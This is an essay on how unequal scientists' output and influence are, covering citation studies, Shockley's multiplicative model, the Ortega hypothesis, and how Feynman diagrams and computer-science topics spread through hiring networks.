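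The trend is different when scientists are compared only with others who started publishing in the same year. *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023) made this comparison using data on more than 5 million authors in 57 disciplines, about a fifth of whom stayed active long enough to be ranked. Inequality in citations to early work fell across the groups that started between 1986 and 2003, then began to rise again in later groups.

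The two studies needn't conflict. Nielsen and Andersen compared scientists of all ages together, so their trend includes any growing gap between established scientists and newcomers, which Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded. The rise from 14% to 21% is therefore not evidence that the ablest scientists of each generation are pulling further ahead of their peers.

More recent data show the same general pattern but don't settle that point. Cosmos magazine describes an analysis of 28.5 million papers from 1996 to 2021 and 8.2 million authors. The researchers used twelve measures of performance, including citations, co-authors and first-author papers, and found a small "top class" with a disproportionate share of the output.

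### Shockley's argument: modest advantages multiply

Lotka warned that the form of his distribution "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations". Many different processes can produce the same curve. Scientists' output can be vastly unequal even if their ability is not, although the simplest explanation is that some are vastly more able than others.

The physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, made this argument after studying publication records in large research laboratories. Shockley (1957) found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. No ordinary human ability seems to vary that much. His explanation was that publishing a paper requires success at a series of separate steps, and he listed eight:

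1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it effectively
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing it well enough
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit it
8. making the changes that a journal asks for

If output depends on the product of the eight abilities, small advantages compound. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at every step will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), and one who is 63% better at every step will publish about 50 times as much.

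Multiplication also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output therefore follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people are bunched near the bottom and a few are far above them.

This makes it hard to infer influence from output, because most of the eight steps have little to do with judging other people's ideas. Someone who publishes 26 times as much as a colleague might be only 50% better at recognising a worthwhile result, or even worse at it if their other advantages were larger. The best judge of a new method may have published little because she is slow to submit papers.

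The factors also don't have to be personal qualities. Shockley's paper treated them as traits of individuals, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* finds the roots of his later support for eugenics there. But his explanation of how small differences produce large gaps works equally well when the differences are a lighter teaching load, a good technician or a supervisor who knows the editors.

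### A stable personal factor

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced the Q-model to try to separate a scientist's own effect on citations from luck. The model treats a paper's citations as luck multiplied by *Q*, a factor that is fixed for each scientist. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists.

Their first result made success look random. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any paper the physicist wrote, so for someone who wrote 50, the third had the same chance as the forty-third. Scientists often have their greatest success early because they tend to publish most when they are young.

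Scientists with a very successful paper, however, tended to have better-cited papers in general, which a lottery alone would not explain. If all scientists drew their papers from the same pool, prolific authors would have better best papers only because they drew more often, and their other papers would be no better cited than anyone else's. The Q-model accounts for the differences between scientists by giving each one a different multiplier.

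Sinatra and colleagues report that *Q* stays stable during a career and that the model predicts a scientist's h-index and prizes. This makes the model useful for forecasting, but it doesn't identify what *Q* is. *Q* could partly reflect where someone works or what they study, because a scientist who spends thirty years in a famous department or a popular specialty also has a stable advantage. The subject alone can greatly increase citations, even if the scientists are no better than before. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20% of the citations to papers from 2020 and 2021 went to work on COVID-19.

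*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that the Q-model is designed to explain differences between people and explains little about changes within one career. The paper proposes that a scientist's typical impact rises for a time and then falls back, so a single *Q* would average over a good period and a more ordinary one.

Mikhail Simkin doubts that hidden talent is needed to explain the pattern. He accepts that his older model of random citing and copying contradicts the physicists' data, but shows that an upgraded version can reproduce the pattern without any differences in talent. A good fit to the Q-model is therefore weak evidence for talent, though Simkin's result doesn't prove that talent plays no part.

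### Success that leads to more success

The Matthew effect is the tendency of recognised scientists to receive more credit and resources than lesser-known ones for work of the same quality. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in 1968 after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. If the effect is strong, two equally able scientists can end up with very different careers because one had early luck.

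The Matthew effect is difficult to test, since early success may also be a sign of ability. Sun and colleagues found that scientists in the top tenth for citations in their first five years were especially likely to remain there in the next five. Either talent or the Matthew effect would produce that result. Joo and co-authors studied 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people in research, sport, sales and other occupations. Extremely unequal output was more common in jobs with features that should help success build on itself, such as complex work and a lot of autonomy. This is only an association, and such jobs may also give talent more room to show.

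In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt used Dutch grants for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates to test whether winning a grant leads to more funding later. Reviewers scored the applicants, and the grants went to the highest scorers until the money ran out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same scores, so any later difference between them probably came from winning. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants.

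This is good evidence that success attracts resources, but funding is not the same as citations or influence. Early failure also doesn't always hold scientists back. Sun and colleagues cite work in which some went on to sustained success after narrowly missing a grant.

Resources help scientists publish more papers, as Zhang and colleagues found with funded labour at prestigious universities. An early grant can pay for a doctoral student, whose papers carry the supervisor's name and help the supervisor win the next grant. After twenty years of this, the supervisor may have published ten times as many papers as an equally competent rival.

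### From unequal output to influence

The skew in papers and citations makes very unequal influence possible, and co-authorship may be one way it happens. About two papers in five had at least one author who published every year, so many occasional authors must have worked directly with a member of that small group. They could have learned methods from these colleagues or been told which ones to use.

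But counts of papers and citations don't show who persuaded whom, and the fifty users who made Ana's method standard got no citations for it. Even a heavily cited author may have little control over what others do, because people cite papers for data, for background or to disagree with them. Citations can at least show whether eminent scientists build mainly on each other's work or on ordinary colleagues' work.

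Unequal output is therefore compatible with both views of how ideas spread. The most productive scientists may write much of the literature without deciding which ideas other scientists adopt. Estimates of how far the best AI researchers exceed median ones call for the same caution, because a large gap in output need not mean an equally large gap in influence.

### Paper counts since text-generating AI

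All the large counts above end before 2023, when researchers began to use text-generating AI widely. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They looked for signs of AI-written text and compared authors' output before and after those signs first appeared. Adopting the tools was associated with a 24% to 89% increase in output, depending on the field and the author's background.

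The gains were largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write in English as a second language. That fits Shockley's account, in which output is the product of eight factors, including writing. If a tool doubles someone's effectiveness at writing, their output doubles, although they are no better at choosing problems or recognising good results. Some of the increase may have other causes, because the study's only evidence of AI use was the text itself, and people may have adopted the tools when they had more to publish.

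A paper count from 2025 is therefore hard to compare with one from 2015. If slow writers gain most from AI tools, papers could become more evenly spread among scientists even if their abilities don't change. It has also become harder to judge a paper by its prose. More complex writing tended to go with better papers before these tools, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the reverse among papers written with AI. Citations may also shift, because authors who used the tools cited more books and more recent, less-cited work.

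## Whose work physicists and other scientists build on

Counts of papers and citations show how unequal scientists are, but not where the citations come from. The most important papers could still draw mainly on the work of little-known scientists, while most citations to famous scientists come from minor papers. Reference lists can help settle this because they record, at least roughly, which earlier work a paper used.

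### The Coles' test in physics

Jonathan and Stephen Cole began their 1972 study with 84 university physicists in the United States. They took each physicist's most cited paper and ranked the authors in its reference list by employer, awards and citations. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of the dispute, reports that physicists at nine leading departments made up 21% of the profession and received 60% of the references, while physicists with at least one award made up 26% and received 70%.

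Per head, the award winners received about 6.6 times as many of these references as other physicists. A group of that size would need only about 2.8 times as many per head to receive as many references as everyone else combined. But the award winners made up a quarter of the profession, which is a large elite, and 30% of the references went to physicists with no award.

Leading physicists might cite each other just because they move in the same circles. The Coles therefore also looked at papers in the journal *Physical Review*, including some that had attracted few citations. These little-cited papers also relied disproportionately on the elite's work. This matters more than the first result, because the Ortega hypothesis could still be true if ordinary physicists built on each other's work and only the elite ignored it.

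The Coles also checked whether citations followed fame instead of quality. If winning a Nobel Prize attracted citations, recent laureates should have had more than future laureates. In the citation index for 1961, physicists who had won in the previous few years averaged 42 citations, those who would win in the next few averaged 62, and other scientists averaged 5.5. So the prize itself can't explain the high counts, although many of the future laureates were probably already famous among physicists.

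### How many physicists physics needs

In 1966, 80% of the articles published in *Physical Review* in 1963 were cited four times or fewer, and 47% were cited once or not at all. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. Dixon (1972) was less tentative in *Shoddy research*, asking why the number of unproductive scientists should not be curbed.

One objection is that 15–20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite. The Coles replied that other people could have done this work. Murray Gell-Mann, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, would be hard to replace, but someone he cited once would be much easier to replace. The Coles compared such scientists to laboratory technicians, who do necessary work that many other people could do.

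Another objection is that ordinary scientists train the next generation. The Coles answered that the elite mostly trains its own successors, since 80% of American Nobel laureates had doctorates from only nine universities. They thought departments could recognise promising applicants well enough to halve the number of new physics doctorates. But they worried that some very bright people would choose other careers if the profession were smaller.

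Thirteen years later, Stephen Cole published evidence against this conclusion. He and G. S. Meyer studied American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when the hiring of assistant professors rose and then fell. If the supply of good physicists were fixed, the extra recruits in the years of heavy hiring should have been mediocre, and a smaller share of those cohorts should have produced well-cited work. The share hardly changed. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance depends on how many people enter science, and said that their data did not support the 1972 view.

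Nintil points out that most recruits in every cohort still had little impact. Of those hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in eleven years. A department that could have identified them in advance would have lost little by not hiring them. The results suggest that departments could not identify them, because the quality of recruits did not improve when departments hired fewer people.

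### Reference lists from 2003

Bornmann and colleagues made a similar comparison on a far larger scale. They took about 870,000 articles and conference papers published in 6,578 journals in 2003 and looked up the papers from 1996 onwards that these cited. They counted each paper's citations over the five years after it appeared, then sorted both the citing and the cited papers into six classes, from the top 1% by citations down to the bottom half.

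Highly cited papers fill much of any field's reference lists by definition, so it is more informative to compare the papers that do the citing. In all four areas of science, papers in the top 1% by citations gave a larger share of their references to earlier top-1% papers than less cited papers did. Medium-cited papers referred more often to medium-cited work.

| Area | Papers from 2003 | References followed up | Share of references to the top 1% of papers | Difference between highly cited and other citing papers |
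|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3,809,845 | over 20% | large |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2,373,799 | over 20% | large |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3,317,683 | under 20% | much smaller |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | 278,146 | under 10% | smallest |

The fourth column covers all the citing papers in an area. Nintil reads the published graph as showing that, in the life sciences, more than half of the references in top-1% papers went to other top-1% papers.

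Oddly, the pattern is weaker in the physical sciences, where the Coles had found it, than in biology and medicine. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that the life sciences share more goals and methods, while the social sciences are split into schools that take little notice of each other. Another possible reason is gaps in the database, which covered 43% of references in the life sciences and 31% in the health and physical sciences. The paper gives only 3% for the social sciences, but this may be a misprint, because it would mean the average social science paper had at least 225 references.

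Authors might also cite papers just because many others do. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for authors to know how often others would cite them. The results were almost the same. This rules out authors choosing papers by their citation counts, but not deferring to famous names, because they could still see who wrote each paper.

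The researchers acknowledge other limits. Large research programmes may cite their own work heavily, and the researchers could not remove self-citations reliably because so many scientists share a name. The database held 8,173 documents from 2009 by authors called Singh. Top papers also gave a notable share of their references to medium-cited work, and the study cannot show whether anyone could have written those top papers without it.

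Two other problems seem at least as serious. The study ranks papers, but the Newton hypothesis is about people, and an ordinary scientist can write one very highly cited paper. Popular topics could also produce the pattern without any giants. If ten thousand people study one disease and a hundred study another, papers on the first will tend to get more citations and to cite papers that also got more, whoever wrote them.

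### Results from other fields

*A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis* (Kretschmer and Müller, 1990) reviews smaller tests from the 1980s. Studies of criminology and American sociology agreed with the Coles. A study of Dutch physicists found the same tendency, but its author did not think the tendency was strong enough to reject the Ortega hypothesis completely. The more experienced Dutch physicists also tended to cite authors with fewer citations, which does not fit well with the idea that eminent scientists rely mainly on each other.

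In their own test, Kretschmer and Müller ranked authors by how many papers they had published in a given journal. In three of the four journals, authors cited people with about as many papers as themselves more often than chance would predict. In the *Czechoslovak Journal of Physics*, for example, foreign authors with one paper there made 50 references to other foreign authors, 44 of them to people who also had only one.

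In the Coles' data everyone relied on the elite, but here scientists seem to cite others of their own rank, so typical researchers may build on the work of other typical researchers. The fourth journal, in social psychology, did not show this pattern. The ranking is also crude, since a world-famous physicist who published once in the Czechoslovak journal would count as a minor author.

A later paper, *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017), argues that the success of collaborative online portals refutes the Newton hypothesis. Such portals may show that many small contributions can add up to something useful, but this is weak evidence about which earlier work a discovery depended on.

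### What reference lists get wrong

MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, argued that this whole line of research used faulty data and that its results were an artefact. They recommended suspending any policy based on it. Their main complaint was that reference lists leave out most of what scientists use. Kretschmer and Müller report the MacRobertses' estimate that only about 15% of the influence on a paper appears in its references.

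If that figure is right, the omissions could reverse the Coles' result. Award winners received 70% of the references. Suppose that references capture 15% of all influence, and that the other 85% comes equally from every physicist, so that award winners supply 26% of it. Their share of the total would then be

0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 26% ≈ 33%

and physicists without awards would have supplied two thirds of what the papers used. For award winners to have supplied at least half, they would need to account for about 46% of the uncited influence.

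Nintil doubts that modern papers leave out so much, and expects uncited influence to be even more concentrated than cited influence. Biologists constantly use PCR, a method for copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it. If they cited it every time, one already famous paper would gain a huge number of citations. Nintil admits that this assumption needs testing. The assumption is probably right for celebrated methods, but less clearly right for the many small improvements to instruments, software and laboratory routines that no one person is famous for.

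PCR is an example of what sociologists call obliteration by incorporation, in which researchers take an idea so much for granted that they stop citing its source. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to trace ideas by their words rather than by citations. *Most cited physicists*, a ranking for 1981–1997, notes that authors often don't cite papers that everyone in the field knows, though very few papers are that well known. Missing citations are more likely to hide the influence of eminent scientists than to exaggerate it, so correcting for them would probably strengthen the evidence for the Newton hypothesis.

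Citation counts can overstate the influence of famous authors when papers cite them in place of lesser-known sources. If a paper draws together the findings of ten others, later authors may cite only that paper, and the ten gradually disappear from reference lists although everyone still relies on them. High-status authors may also attract citations that have little to do with the content of their work, a form of the Matthew effect. In the Coles' data, the award winners' share would fall to half only if about 29% of the references to them should have gone to other physicists.

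Fame alone probably doesn't misdirect that many citations. Nintil describes a 2013 study in which Azoulay and colleagues looked at scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. The researchers compared citations to papers the winners had written before the appointment with citations to similar papers by others. Papers from the year before gained about three extra citations each, and older ones gained none. However, the winners were already successful, so the study provides little evidence about the gap between a well-known scientist and an unknown one. It also doesn't cover the case of the ten forgotten papers, where the cited author need not be famous.

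Some citations are also perfunctory. If authors scatter these at random, they only make the result less clear. Even if eminent scientists owe their position largely to luck, as Turner and Chubin proposed in 1976, others still build on their work. But the case for reserving funds for them would then be weaker, because other scientists might have done as well with the same luck.

Another objection is that the percentages, even if correct, don't show how much a discovery depended on each cited work. A paper might have ten references, nine to leading theorists and one to a table of measurements from an obscure laboratory. If the theory can't be tested without the table, the discovery depended on that laboratory even though it accounts for only 10% of the references. The Coles answered that another laboratory could have made the same measurements. That may be true of any single laboratory, but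 some laboratories must exist to do the work. The objection therefore weakens the case for a much smaller profession more than it weakens the finding about whose work scientists cite.

Ortega's own view seems to have been closer to the Newton hypothesis than to the Ortega hypothesis, but that doesn't affect these numbers.

### Is science a strong-link problem?

In 2023 Adam Mastroianni, then at Columbia Business School, argued more generally that only the best work matters. *Science is a strong-link problem*, a post on his blog Experimental History, distinguishes weak-link problems from strong-link ones. In a weak-link problem, such as food safety, overall quality depends on the worst cases. In a strong-link problem, such as music, it depends on the best, because people can ignore everything else.

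Mastroianni puts science in the second group because, in the long run, better theories have survived and worse ones have disappeared. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. They no longer do, and the old belief does today's chemists no harm. He concludes that peer review and competitive grants are mistakes. They are meant to remove bad work, but reviewers also tend to turn down novel or risky work, some of which would have been the best.

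Mastroianni and the Coles agree that a small part of science matters most, but they recommend nearly opposite policies because they disagree about whether anyone can recognise that part in advance. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 ideas will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 500 about 3.0. Cutting half the ideas at random therefore lowers the quality of the best one only slightly on average. Cutting the worst half doesn't lower it at all, and cutting the strangest half might lower it a great deal. Cole and Meyer's results support Mastroianni on this point, since departments that hired fewer physicists did not end up with better ones.

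Mastroianni's historical argument is weaker. The theories we remember as discredited are ones that better theories replaced. A good idea that everyone ignored would leave little trace, so we can't tell from the historical record how often this happens. He also concedes that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a human lifetime. The median-researcher claim is about that interim, when bad ideas can occupy a whole field.

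One reader of the post argued that science is also an "average-level" problem, because people use ordinary studies to answer many small practical questions. A doctor choosing a common drug needs the typical trial of that drug to be sound, and a brilliant discovery elsewhere doesn't help. Another reader, in the comments on Experimental History, accepted that understanding the world is a strong-link problem but thought that making sure everyone believes the right things is a weak-link problem.

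Evidence from psychology supports these readers. Mastroianni sees little point in large replication projects because he thinks most studies don't matter. But many of the findings that failed to replicate came from prominent journals. Psychologists could not ignore the bad work and use the good, because they had no reliable way to tell them apart.

The strong-link argument is also about which work matters in the end, not who spread it. The studies of reference lists don't show who spread it either, only whose work later authors cite.

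## Feynman diagrams and computer science hiring: ideas carried by people who change jobs

Reference lists rarely show how an idea passed from one researcher to the next. Letters, lecture notes and interviews are better evidence, and many survive for Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that physicist Richard Feynman introduced in 1948. In *Drawing Theories Apart*, David Kaiser (2005) followed generations of young theorists as they learned to use them. The diagrams spread mostly through people who changed jobs. Computer scientists have since tested whether ideas in their own field spread the same way.

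### Feynman's invention and its first audience

A Feynman diagram is a drawing of one way particles can interact, such as two electrons exchanging a photon (a particle of light). Each line and junction corresponds to part of a formula, so a physicist can draw all the possibilities, turn each drawing into a term, and use the sum to calculate how likely the interaction is.

Physicists needed such a method for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged particles affect each other. Two electrons can exchange any number of photons, but each extra exchange makes a term in the calculation about 137 times smaller, so the first few terms should give a good answer. Even those were hard to calculate. In the mid-1930s a student of Werner Heisenberg's attempted only the first round of corrections and ended up with hundreds of terms, some several lines long. Many calculations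 also gave infinite answers.

Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) describes how Feynman first presented his diagrams in the spring of 1948, at a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania, where nobody seemed able to follow him. He spoke late in the day, after Julian Schwinger of Harvard had lectured for hours on a method of his own that used no diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller interrupted Feynman to ask how the drawings fitted the principles of quantum physics, and others asked what the rules were. Even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the theory, needed repeated coaching afterwards. Robert Marshak, who had also been at the meeting, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him.

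This meeting didn't launch the diagrams, as it should have if leading scientists quickly recognised good ideas and everyone else copied them. One rushed talk is weak evidence about leading scientists in general. But Bethe had plenty of time with Feynman and still struggled with the diagrams, which suggests that the rush wasn't the only problem.

### Freeman Dyson and the Princeton postdocs

Freeman Dyson, a young English mathematician, came to Cornell in 1947 to study physics with Bethe. He talked with Feynman throughout the spring of 1948 and drove across the country with him that summer. He then got to know Schwinger at a summer school in Michigan. By September he was the only person who had spent long hours discussing the new methods with both men.

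Dyson wrote two papers that appeared months before Feynman's. He proved that Feynman's method was mathematically equivalent to Schwinger's and to a third by the Japanese physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga. He gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and converting them into formulas, and derived those rules from the underlying theory, which Feynman had not tried to do. He also showed how to remove the infinities from calculations of any complexity, whereas the other three had managed only the first round of corrections. Years later, physicists were still citing Dyson's papers more often than Feynman's.

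Published rules were not enough to spread the diagrams, however. Dyson spent the autumn of 1948 with eleven other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton whose new director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was taking on more postdoctoral researchers for two-year stays. Their offices were unfinished, so for much of the autumn they shared one room, where Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams and organised joint calculations. In the best known of these, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll calculated the strength of an electron's magnetism. In units where the simplest theory gives exactly 1, they got 1.001147, very close to the latest measurements.

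Physicists could compare this number with experiments and see that the diagrams worked, but most could not use the diagrams themselves until someone taught them how. The Princeton postdocs taught the method when they left for teaching jobs in other departments and trained their own students.

By Kaiser's count, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton postdocs, or students and colleagues they had trained, submitted more than four fifths of the articles. All but two of the authors who had not learned from Dyson or his trainees had dealt directly with Feynman.

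If none of the postdocs joined a department, its physicists went years without using the diagrams, even though anyone could read the instructions. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson had taught, advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his thesis topic or leave graduate school. Rohrlich did not think the student could learn the methods alone, and nobody from the Princeton group worked nearby to teach him.

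More than 80% of the authors who used the diagrams were still graduate students or postdocs when they began, and most of the rest had held their doctorates for less than seven years. Older physicists mostly kept using their existing methods. Competence and fame don't explain this pattern well, since many physicists who didn't adopt the diagrams were better than the students who did. Students had time to learn a new technique, and a reason to learn it if their adviser used it.

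### Inventor, explainer, carriers and users

Feynman had the idea, Dyson made it usable, the postdocs took it to other departments, and their students made it routine. Most of the 114 authors who spread the diagrams were young and unknown, but a large share of them used the diagrams because Dyson had taught them or their teachers. His influence weight was enormous, though in 1948 he was a 24-year-old without a doctorate. He did not share the Nobel Prize for this work, which went to Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga.

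Senior physicists influenced the spread of Feynman diagrams more by helping or hindering the people who used them than by using the diagrams themselves. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, report that Oppenheimer was sceptical at first and effectively stopped Dyson from winning over the other postdocs for several weeks, until Bethe intervened. Lev Landau banned discussion of the diagrams in his influential Moscow seminar and told one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. Schwinger's students at Harvard learned something about the diagrams but made little use of them in their early work. Schwinger later remarked disparagingly that Feynman diagrams had "brought computation to the masses".

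These episodes don't fit either side of the argument about typical and top researchers very well. Leading physicists could delay the diagrams within their own institutions, which is more power than a typical researcher has. But Oppenheimer gave way within weeks, and Schwinger's low opinion of the diagrams did not stop physicists elsewhere in America from adopting them. Bethe's intervention may have mattered a great deal, but we can't tell whether the diagrams would have spread as fast without it.

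### What users did with the diagrams

Feynman had even less control over how physicists used his diagrams. He and Dyson had designed them for long, precise calculations in quantum electrodynamics, like the one by Karplus and Kroll. According to Kaiser, fewer than 20% of the articles that used diagrams in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954 used them for such calculations. More than half were about nuclear particles, which physicists were discovering by the dozen in new accelerators.

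The original method did not work for nuclear particles. The force between them is much stronger than the force between electrons, so where the electrical calculation multiplies each further term by about 1/137, the nuclear one multiplies it by something between 7 and 57. More complicated diagrams then contribute more than simple ones, and it makes no sense to stop after the first few. Feynman saw the problem and wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1951, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons are one family of these particles.)

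Young physicists used the diagrams anyway, but for other purposes. Some treated them as pictures of collisions and used them to classify which particles took part in which reactions. Others used them to estimate which of two effects would be stronger, without calculating either. Departments developed their own styles, so students at Cornell drew diagrams that looked like their teachers' and unlike those at Columbia or Rochester. By the early 1960s Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley was trying to use the diagrams to build a new theory that would replace the one Dyson had derived them from. Physicists had no sound way to apply the original method to the strong nuclear force until 1973.

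Part of this history fits Wentworth's argument. For more than twenty years, large numbers of physicists used Feynman diagrams on problems where Feynman had warned against trusting them. But many had stopped using the diagrams for the calculations he was warning about, so they were not simply repeating an error. They kept drawing diagrams because they had learned to begin every problem with one. Some teachers set homework in which students only had to draw the right diagrams, without writing any formulas.

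### Fitting the spread to models of epidemics

The diagrams also reached other countries at different speeds. Japanese physicists adopted them quickly because Tomonaga's work had prepared them, several visited the Institute in Princeton, and a new association of particle theorists circulated a newsletter with the latest methods. Soviet physicists had almost no informal contact with Americans after the late 1940s. They began to use the diagrams at a similar pace only after 1955, when exchange programmes brought physicists from the two countries together for long visits.

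Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues compared these histories using models of how disease spreads. They counted users of the diagrams by going through each country's main physics journal page by page, because citations didn't reliably show who used them. Many early authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s many used the diagrams without citing either man. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan, and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union.

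The simplest model sorts physicists into potential users, users and former users. Each user wins over potential users at a rate β per year when nearly everyone is still a potential user, and users stop at a combined rate γ + μ, where γ is the rate of losing interest and μ the rate of leaving the field. The average number of people one user would win over in total is then

*R*₀ = β / (γ + μ)

An idea spreads if *R*₀ is above 1. For the United States, the best fit had β ≈ 0.53 and γ + μ ≈ 0.045, which gives an *R*₀ of about 12. An American user would win over roughly one colleague every two years for about 22 years. In Japan, a user would win over two a year for about 25 years, or 50 in all.

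A second model adds a period of learning between first contact and first use. A third also adds sceptics, who can discourage others, and lets further contact with users speed up learning. The table gives the best-fitting *R*₀ for each model.

| Country | Simplest model | With learning | With learning and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Japan | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 53 | 19 |

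Japan comes first in all three models, which fits the historical account. The *R*₀ values are much less reliable, since those for the Soviet Union differ by a factor of nine. They also depend on how long physicists keep using an idea, which nobody can measure from six to eight years of data. Bettencourt and colleagues capped the average at 40 years, and in both of the more complicated models the best American fit is exactly at that cap, so a different cap would have given a different *R*₀.

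The third model fits best, particularly for the United States, where its average error is about 1.5 authors per data point, compared with 2.8 for the simplest model. But it has twelve adjustable numbers instead of seven, so we would expect it to fit better. Bettencourt and colleagues prefer it partly because it includes factors they know mattered, such as apprenticeship and resistance. Across all three countries, they know of only one case in which a few physicists learned the diagrams well enough from publications alone.

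None of these models can show who mattered most, because they give every user the same chance of winning over every potential user. They treat Dyson the same as a student who has just published a first paper. The models describe how readily a country's physicists took up the diagrams, but evidence of differences between individuals has to come from Kaiser's history.

### Telling hired ideas from home-grown ones

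Feynman diagrams could easily be an unusual case, because they were hard to learn from a book and appeared just as American physics departments were growing very fast. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018), by the computer scientist Allison Morgan and three colleagues, cites the diagrams as a precedent and looks for the same mechanism in computer science.

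The researchers started from the hiring network used to rank universities by prestige, which covers 205 departments and 5,032 faculty members. They had publication records for 2,583 of these faculty members, totaling 200,476 papers. They chose five topics, asked at least two experts on each to list its keywords, searched the paper titles for those words and checked the matches by hand.

A department adopted a topic when somebody there first published on it. Morgan and colleagues counted this as adoption by hiring if a newcomer had already worked on the topic, kept working on it after arriving, and had no colleague there who had published on it before. They treated papers published up to two years after the move as earlier work, because work often takes that long to appear. If someone already on the staff took up the topic first, they counted it as adoption without hiring.

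Of the 241 adoptions, 88 (37%) came through hiring. In 81% of those, the newcomer had trained at a more prestigious university than the one that hired them. This is about what we would expect if ideas went wherever people went, because only about 12% of computer science faculty work somewhere more prestigious than where they trained.

The 37% also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance, since some newcomers would be the first in their department to publish on a topic even if hiring had no effect. Morgan and colleagues estimated that rate by keeping every person's publication dates and shuffling the titles at random among all the papers.

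| Topic | Papers found | Adoptions by hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 122 | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 71 | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 217 | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 167 | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 1,116 | 35% | 34% |

For the first four topics, the share of adoptions due to hiring is 10 to 27 percentage points higher than chance would produce, and all four differences are statistically significant. Hiring does carry some ideas between departments, but in every topic most adoptions came from people already in the department.

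These adoptions also differ from what happened in physics, where the Princeton postdocs taught the diagrams to people who had never used them. In computer science, a department counts as an adopter as soon as it hires one person who works on a topic, even if none of their colleagues takes it up. The idea has reached a new place, but it may not have spread to any new researchers. Adoption is also partly the department's choice, since it may have hired the newcomer because its existing members already wanted somebody in that area.

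### Why deep learning was different

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the exception. Departments adopted it through hiring 35% of the time, compared with the 34% expected by chance.

Morgan and colleagues offer several explanations. Their data cover only some of the faculty, so they may have missed some hires who brought the topic with them. Deep learning may be a broader and less well-defined topic than the others. It was also so popular that many existing staff took it up without waiting for a specialist, perhaps because it was an especially good idea.

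Another possible explanation is the test itself. Departments adopted deep learning through hiring exactly as often as they adopted topic modelling, a method for finding themes in collections of text, but the chance figures were 34% and 23% respectively. Across the five topics, the chance figure rises with the number of papers, from 20% for the smallest topic to 34% for the largest. This makes sense because a newcomer counts only if they have at least two papers on the topic, one from before or around the time of the move and one from later. Random shuffling will give many more people two papers when a topic has over a thousand. An equally strong hiring effect would therefore be harder to detect for deep learning than for a small topic.

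The faculty list also dates from the 2011–12 academic year, so it includes existing staff who switched to deep learning but nobody hired during the boom that followed. The result is therefore weak evidence that hiring did not matter for deep learning. It is better evidence that hiring was not necessary, since about two thirds of the departments that took up deep learning did so through people they already employed. Computer scientists could apparently learn it from papers, software and conferences, whereas hardly any physicists had managed to learn Feynman diagrams without personal contact.

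### Simulating where an idea starts

Having found that hiring can carry ideas, the team asked how much it helps an idea to start at a prestigious university. They could not observe this directly, since nobody can release the same idea from two universities and compare the results. They simulated it instead:

1. They drew an arrow from one university to another for every person who had trained at the first and worked at the second.
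2. They gave an idea to one university and gave the idea a transmission probability *p*, which stood for its quality.
3. In each round, every university that had just adopted the idea got one chance per outgoing arrow to pass it on, with probability *p*.
4. When no more universities adopted it, they recorded what share of the network it had reached.
5. They repeated this many times from every university and for different values of *p*.

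Multiple arrows are a large part of the advantage. If *p* is 0.1, a university with one graduate on another's staff has a 10% chance of passing on the idea directly, while a university with ten graduates there has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Prestigious universities have far more arrows. Of the 205 departments, 18 trained half of all the faculty.

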